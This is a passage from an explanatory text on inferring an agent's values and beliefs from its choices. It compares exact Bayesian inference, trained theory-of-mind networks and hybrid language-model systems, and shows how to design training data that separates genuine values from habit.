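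*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) models how people learn whether someone is generous, selfish or envious from how that person divides money. Because these motives vary by degree, Stanley and colleagues divide each parameter's range into bins and compute the posterior at every combination. With nine bins per parameter, four parameters produce 6,561 combinations, six produce 531,441 and nine produce 387 million. For the larger models, they use a *particle filter*, which tracks a weighted sample of the combinations instead of all of them. In simulations with one to nine parameters, its results always correlated with those of the full computation at above 0.993, even when the sample contained only 5 per cent of the combinations. It was also typically at least hundreds of times faster.

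Faster computation does not help separate two motives that lead to the same choices. In the standard version of the money task, a person divides a fixed sum with a stranger. If someone with more than half the money gives away one coin, the stranger becomes one coin richer and the gap between them narrows by two. Generosity and dislike of inequality therefore always predict the same gift, much as the certificate and the saved clicks always pointed to supplier A. Stanley and colleagues separate the two motives by having people choose between randomly generated pairs of payoffs. The model must also have a term for each motive. If it has none for generosity, they point out, concern for the stranger will look like dislike of inequality.

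### What a learned reader learns

A learned reader does most of its computation during training. Researchers collect or simulate many agents whose preferences they know, record how each one behaves, and train a network to output the preferences from that behaviour. The network can then estimate a new agent's preferences in a single pass. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because the computation used in training is spread over every later use.

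The usual training objective is to make the average of −ln q(v|x) as small as possible, where q(v|x) is the probability that the network gives to an agent's true preferences v after seeing behaviour x. Now take all the training agents that behaved in one particular way, and let p(v|x) be the share of them with preferences v. Their average loss is

−Σ p(v|x) ln q(v|x) = −Σ p(v|x) ln p(v|x) + Σ p(v|x) ln [p(v|x)/q(v|x)],

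where each sum runs over the possible preferences. The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which the network can't affect. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far q is from p, which is never negative and is 0 only if q equals p. The best possible output is therefore p(v|x), which is the posterior probability for an observer whose prior is the make-up of the training population.

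Suppose that 60 per cent of the training agents value labour standards, 40 per cent order by habit, and all of them order coffee in the same way. If the network gives the value explanation a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.67. If it gives 0.9, the loss rises to 0.98. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.6 for every agent, which is the share of training agents who value labour standards. If that share were 90 per cent, the same orders would lead the network to output 0.9. A bigger network or a longer training run would not change either result.

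An early learned reader was ToMnet, from *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), it observed simulated agents collecting coloured squares, then predicted their next actions in a new scene. *Machine Theory of Mind* distinguishes the network's general knowledge of agents, stored in its weights, from its inferences about one agent, stored in a short list of numbers called an *embedding*. *ToMCAT* (2025), which extends the approach to teams, describes the weights as encoding a prior over types of agent. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) calls ToMnet's predictions approximately optimal in Bayesian terms. Given the calculation above, we would expect this of a well-trained reader on agents like those in its training.

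ToMnet could also learn that agents hold false beliefs. But an embedding doesn't have separate entries for what an agent wants and what it believes, so an observer can't easily use it to predict what the agent would do if only its beliefs changed.

### A reader with separate beliefs and desires

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tried to fix this by giving a reader separate outputs for beliefs and desires. They simulated people walking to 24 destinations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each simulated person has fixed preferences and wrongly believes that certain destinations are closed. For each walk, the person picks a category, then a destination in it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest route.

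The reader receives ten of a person's past walks, five recent ones and the first part of the current one. It uses the past and recent walks to estimate the person's preferences and which destinations they believe are closed. It then predicts their destination using only those two estimates and the current path. Doering and colleagues trained it on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated people, and gave it the correct preferences, beliefs and destination for each walk.

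They compared it with a model close to exact inference, which combines how often the person has visited each destination with a Boltzmann model of each step. This model has the advantage of an explicit rule for near-shortest routes, so Doering and colleagues treat it as an approximate ceiling. The table shows how often each model's first guess at the destination was right:

| Share of the path seen | Near-exact model | Structured reader | Reader of the current path only | Structured reader, new people |
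|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 38.1% | 40.6% | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. Around the middle of the walk, the structured reader is slightly more accurate than the near-exact model, so that model's accuracy isn't a true upper limit. At the end of the walk, the reader is far less accurate than the model, because it averages over all the points on the path and so dilutes the last one, which is the destination. The near-exact model avoids this problem by comparing the route with the shortest path to each destination.

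The reader did as well on new people as on familiar ones, but the new people differed only in their preferences. They used the same map, chose from the same six categories and planned their routes the same way. The test therefore does not show how well the reader would do on someone who walks to an old destination from habit, which nobody in the simulation does. If someone did, the reader could only represent the habit as a desire or a false belief.

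Because the reader's estimates of beliefs and desires are explicit, Doering and colleagues could change one and see how the prediction changed. Halfway through a walk, they replaced the estimated preferences with an equal liking for the four destinations in another category. This raised the predicted probability of going to a destination in that category by 34 percentage points on average. Using a typical set of estimated preferences for the category, which is less extreme, raised it by about 15 points.

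The same test was much less successful for beliefs. When the researchers told the reader that a person believed their actual destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar people and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because the simulated people never head for a destination they believe is closed. A version of the reader that did not estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well as the full one. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a reader represents an agent's mind correctly.

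The training objective also affects what the outputs mean. People in the simulation believe a destination is closed in only about 13.5 per cent of cases, so Doering and colleagues weighted errors on those cases five times as heavily as errors on the others. With that weighting, the best output for a destination that has a 20 per cent chance of being believed closed is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56 per cent. The estimates of beliefs were right 76.1 per cent of the time overall, while answering "open" every time would have been right about 86 per cent of the time, but the estimates did find some of the false beliefs, which always answering "open" would not have done.

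The objective for preferences leads to a different problem, because the best output is the average of all the preferences that fit the record. If half the people with a certain record always exercised and the other half always studied, the best output would be an even split, the same as for someone who divided their time equally.

Doering and colleagues say they do not claim that beliefs and desires are identifiable without labels. Their reader separates the two because its training examples include the right answers. It's also unclear how much accuracy the separate outputs add. In the main experiment, the structured reader usually did better than one that had the same training but predicted destinations directly from all the walks. In a separate check with five training runs per model, the direct reader did better, scoring 25.3 per cent against the structured reader's 19.6 per cent.

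### Values and surface features in the same examples

A language model can act as a reader without special training by predicting someone's next choice from examples of earlier ones. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such predictions follow the person's values or a surface feature that happened to accompany them.

In each test, an invented user chooses one AI assistant from each of several pairs. The user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that puts fairness first and speaks informally. The model then has to predict the same user's choice between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that puts fairness first. Ashkinaze and colleagues used 11 values, including honesty-related duties, justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that people had judged to be fairly trivial and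 neutral. The choices covered eight fields, such as healthcare and finance.

Nine language models followed the value in 30 per cent of their answers on average, and every model did so less than half the time. Tradition was the only value they followed about as often as the surface feature (51 per cent). Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. All nine came out by April 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

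The 30 per cent figure isn't a measure of accuracy, because the examples don't show which answer is right. The value and the surface feature always occur together, so both explain the user's choices equally well, and a Bayesian observer would be left with her prior. More examples of the same kind shouldn't help, and they didn't. Models followed the value in 31 per cent of answers with the fewest examples and 30 per cent with 40. The score therefore shows which explanation the models favour when the evidence fits both equally well, but not how strongly they favour it. A model that gave the surface feature a 55 per cent chance and always chose the likelier answer would score zero.

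Some users care more about style than about an assistant's principles, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict a user's choice from the value. They had people check the examples but didn't report how people would answer the test questions. People who were told which value a user preferred could identify the option that user would choose 91 per cent of the time, but in those pairs the surface feature and the value still favoured the same option.

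When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to generalise from the underlying value, the average rose only to 33 per cent, and six of the nine models improved significantly. This version is more revealing because the instructions removed the doubt about which explanation to use, so a model that had worked out the user's value should have followed it nearly every time. The models did well when told which values the options embodied, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the value from the choices. Asking them to reason step by step without the instruction lowered the average to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

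The best remedy is an example in which the value and the surface feature predict different choices. Suppose a reader gives the value explanation a probability of 0.3, and each explanation predicts the user's choices correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the user then picks an informal assistant that avoids harm over a formal one that doesn't, the probability rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Forty more of the original examples would have left it at 0.3, because both explanations predict the same choices in them.

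### Language models inside Bayes' rule

Hybrid systems use a language model for the parts of inverse planning that are hard to write by hand, and ordinary arithmetic for the rest. In Gelpí and colleagues' system, GPT-4o writes 20 hypotheses about what an agent prefers, then estimates how probable each available action is under each hypothesis. A program multiplies these estimates by the priors and divides by the total.

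In their version of the restaurant task, the agent turned back from a closed Japanese restaurant and ate Chinese food. The hybrid gave a 48.4 per cent probability to the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican. When GPT-4o produced the posterior directly, it gave that ranking 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent if the prompt led it through the same steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the hybrid gave the ranking only 0.3 per cent. Over ten different routes, the hybrid's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact model. Smaller language models benefited most from leaving the arithmetic to a program.

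Another of their experiments comes closer to separating a preference from convenience. Carol wants to plan a party for her colleague Alice and watches her choose four meals. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but on three of the four occasions illness, location or a lack of options leads her to eat something else. Asked directly, the language model put 62.2 per cent of the probability on a liking for plain or comforting food, and only 4.7 per cent on the two correct hypotheses. The hybrid gave the correct ones 37.1 per cent. It could discount the plain meals because it calculated how likely Alice was to choose each meal in her situation under each hypothesis. Someone who loves Thai food will also eat soup when she is ill, so the soup is weak evidence about her tastes. This is a single invented case in which another language model played Alice, but it shows why calculating these likelihoods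 is useful.

Zhang and colleagues use language models to estimate how probable each action is in videos of simulated people searching an apartment. They train a small model on 1,000 simulated videos, each labelled with the person's goals, beliefs and actions. They then use its training to adjust a much larger model that has more general knowledge:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training).

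If the large model gives "open the fridge" a probability of 0.2, and training doubled the small model's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the adjusted probability is 0.4 before rescaling. The system correctly answered 81.3 per cent of questions about people's goals and beliefs, while humans correctly answered 93.0 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues include an explicit error term for the language model's estimates, because small errors can compound over a sequence of actions. The videos contain about 36 actions on average. If the model overstates the probability of each action by 5 per cent under one goal and is accurate under another, the final odds between the two goals will be wrong by a factor of 1.05³⁶, or almost 6. Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't fix a likelihood that is wrong in the same direction at every step.

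The language model can also play a much smaller part. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, recorded 400 older adults describing a route through a supermarket to buy ingredients. A language model turned the transcripts into sequences of movements, and an explicit model then estimated how well each person chose their route and, separately, how much effort they needed to describe it. Measures of effort included pauses, speaking time and the number of characters in the transcript. In partly simulated data, the explicit model could distinguish groups that had almost the same total speaking time and other summary figures. The method assumes everyone has the same goals, so it doesn't infer preferences, but it shows how an observer could use evidence other than choices, such as how long an agent hesitates before each order.

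### Which method to use

The three approaches differ mainly in where the work and the assumptions come in:

| | Exact inference | Learned reader | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each new agent | Planning for every candidate | One pass through a network | Language-model calls for every candidate |
| Source of the prior | The observer | The training population | The observer or the language model |
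| Labels needed | None | Known preferences for many agents | None, or simulated agents for tuning |
| What an observer can inspect | Every assumption and likelihood | The outputs, and the simulator if there was one | The hypotheses and the estimated likelihoods |

A reader is worth training if the observer has many agents to study. If exact inference takes an hour per agent and training takes 1,000 hours, training saves time only after about 1,000 agents. The office manager has one purchasing agent and four explanations, so she can do the exact calculation by hand.

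A method is *well calibrated* if, among agents it gives an 80 per cent chance of having a value, 80 per cent have it. Exact inference is well calibrated if its model and priors are right, and a learned reader can be well calibrated for agents like those it trained on. Good calibration under these conditions is little evidence of good calibration on a new population. Doering and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

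Wrong assumptions affect all three methods. Skalse and Abate's results on small errors in a choice rule apply directly to exact inference, since the observer has to write that rule down. A reader trained on simulated agents inherits the simulator's choice rule, which is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the output. A reader trained on real behaviour can avoid a hand-written choice rule, as Shah and colleagues tried to do, but someone still has to provide the labels. In a hybrid, the assumptions may come from the language model's training text, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may produce stereotyped hypotheses about people.

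Exact inference has an advantage with unfamiliar agents, because it can show that none of the candidates fits well. In the restaurant example, the six rankings together gave the woman's behaviour a probability of 0.16 when the Japanese restaurant was closed but only 0.03 when it was open. That drop would give the observer a reason to look for other explanations. A learned reader's probabilities always add up to 1, so it can give a confident answer about an agent unlike any it has seen. Researchers could train a second network to detect unusual behaviour, but it would only detect behaviour that differs from the training records, and an agent with an unfamiliar planner may behave normally until its circumstances change.

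### Training data that separates value from habit

Suppose the office manager wants to train a reader to distinguish purchasing agents that value labour standards from those that order from A by habit. She simulates 1,000 agents, half of each kind, and records 20 coffee orders from each. Agents of both kinds order from A with probability 0.9, so the best possible reader would give the value explanation a probability of 0.5 every time, even if she simulated a million agents.

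She then adds to each record one order that the agent placed after learning that B had taken over the certificate. Agents with the value now choose B with probability 0.9, and agents acting from habit with probability 0.1. The best reader gives the value explanation 90 per cent if the agent switches and 10 per cent if it stays. The extra order is more useful than adding any number of agents without one, because the two explanations predict different choices after the change.

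The simulated changes must not always happen together. If the certificate and the top place in the list always moved together, the reader could not distinguish a concern for workers from a habit of reading only the first line. Certificates, clicks, list position and the familiar order form can each favour A or B, so the manager should include all 16 combinations. She should also vary the products and websites, or the reader might learn to recognise the green leaf or some other detail of the coffee site.

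Many real agents have both a value and a habit. The agent in the repetition model cared about certificates throughout, but it still had a 42 per cent chance of ordering from A just after the certificate moved. A reader trained only on agents that act purely from values or purely from habit might treat such an order as strong evidence that the agent didn't care. The training population therefore needs agents with different mixtures of planning and habit, and the labels should give the strength of each. It also needs agents that value labour standards but haven't noticed that the certificate moved, since they too would stay with A.

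The manager must also consider how common each kind of agent is. If she trained the reader on equal numbers of each, it would output a 90 per cent probability that an agent has the value after seeing that agent switch. But if only one in ten of the agents she meets has the value, the correct probability is (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50 per cent. She can correct the output if she knows both proportions, but the proportion among the agents she meets is often what she is trying to find out.

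Labels are much harder to get for real people, because nobody can look up whether a shopper acts from a value or a habit. Researchers could record people's ordinary choices, then run an outcome-devaluation test on each person and use the result as the label. A reader trained on this data would predict how someone would respond to devaluation without the test. That would work only if ordinary behaviour contains some clue, such as how quickly people choose or how their choices depend on the previous one. The labels would also share the weaknesses of the test, which can't distinguish a strong habit from poor planning. For beliefs, Doering and colleagues suggest using public announcements. If people change their routes only after a transport company announces a closure, the change is some evidence of what they believed before and after.

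Training a reader on labels from a simulator also builds in assumptions that behaviour cannot test. For example, an agent could want workers to suffer but always act as a well-meaning agent would. If the manager never simulates such agents, the reader will never classify a real agent as one. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the reader gets that assumption from the manager rather than learning it from behaviour.

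To test the reader, she should hold back from training whole types of planner and whole domains, as well as individual agents. For example, she could train it on agents whose habits weaken quickly and test it on agents whose habits last for years, or train it on coffee and clothing orders and test it on furniture orders. A high score on new coffee buyers would show only that it can recognise the kinds of agent she had already thought of.
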